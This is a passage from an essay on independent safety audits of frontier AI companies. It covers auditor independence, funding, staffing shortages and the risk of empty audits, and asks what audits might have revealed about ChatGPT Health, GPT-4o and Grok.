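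Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also discuss having audits paid for by insurers or by a common fund that all developers pay into. A common fund looks more promising, since a developer couldn't punish an honest auditor by withholding the fee. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the auditor, or the developer could pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. An AAL-3 audit would already require payment from a source other than the company.

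Williams and Scurrell propose requiring companies to change auditors regularly. This limits overly close relationships between companies and their auditors, but it is difficult when there are few auditors.

### Too few qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. The shortage matters in Europe, where a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may go without one.

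Many of the people who know enough to audit AI developers also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of any company in which they hold shares, but would let them help with specific technical tasks if they disclose their holdings. The researchers also suggest training academics to do audits and forming mixed teams, in which an accounting firm might examine management while a specialist laboratory tests the models. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit, so that no fault is missed because each team thought it was the other's job to check.

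A sudden legal requirement for audits could lower their quality, because new firms would rush to sell quick ones. Brundage and colleagues recognise this risk and want regular public reports on how many good auditors there are before governments set requirements. The risk is a reasonable argument for starting with the largest developers but a poor one for waiting, since few people will train as AI auditors unless they expect to be hired.

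### Documents without safety

Audits can also produce paperwork without removing the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance and described a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Brundage and colleagues say financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, although the public often assumes that a clean audit rules it out.

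They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed while the tests change, and letting the auditor follow up anything suspicious. Each report would state its assurance level so that readers know what the auditor took on trust. A company could not honestly present a three-week AAL-1 audit as proof that it was hiding nothing. Williams and Scurrell hope their coverage measure would help prevent empty audits, but, as in the invented grid, a developer could improve its score without making anyone safer.

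Inspectors who repeat a sample of audits would probably find more faults, because a second team can catch what the first missed. But this doubles the work on those audits in a field already short of people.

### What audits could have found

An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT Health could have exposed the unreliable crisis banner before launch, since an auditor who sent the same message with and without blood results would have quickly noticed the problem. The asthma case would have been harder, because physicians disagree about the right advice. An AAL-2 auditor could also have asked OpenAI for any unpublished figures on missed emergencies.

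An audit could have helped even more with GPT-4o. An AAL-2 auditor would have seen the release records and interviewed staff. If OpenAI rushed the safety testing, as the Raines allege, the auditor could have reported it in summer 2024, before Adam Raine began using ChatGPT. The auditor could also have checked what happened after OpenAI's software flagged a message for self-harm. A short AAL-1 audit might have missed weaknesses in the safeguards, which OpenAI says can become less reliable in long conversations. No audit could establish whether the chatbot caused his death.

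Brundage and colleagues propose audits only for companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Character.AI might therefore have been exempt, although a companion app built on a much older model can still harm a lonely teenager.

Grok's image editing would have failed almost any competent test, and an AAL-2 auditor could also have learned how many people worked on its safety. The grid that Williams and Scurrell propose would have been less useful, because it describes a system's users rather than those who appear in its images. However, Brundage and colleagues do not give auditors the power to stop a release, so xAI could still have launched the one-click feature after a damning report unless a regulator, insurer or major customer had acted on the findings.
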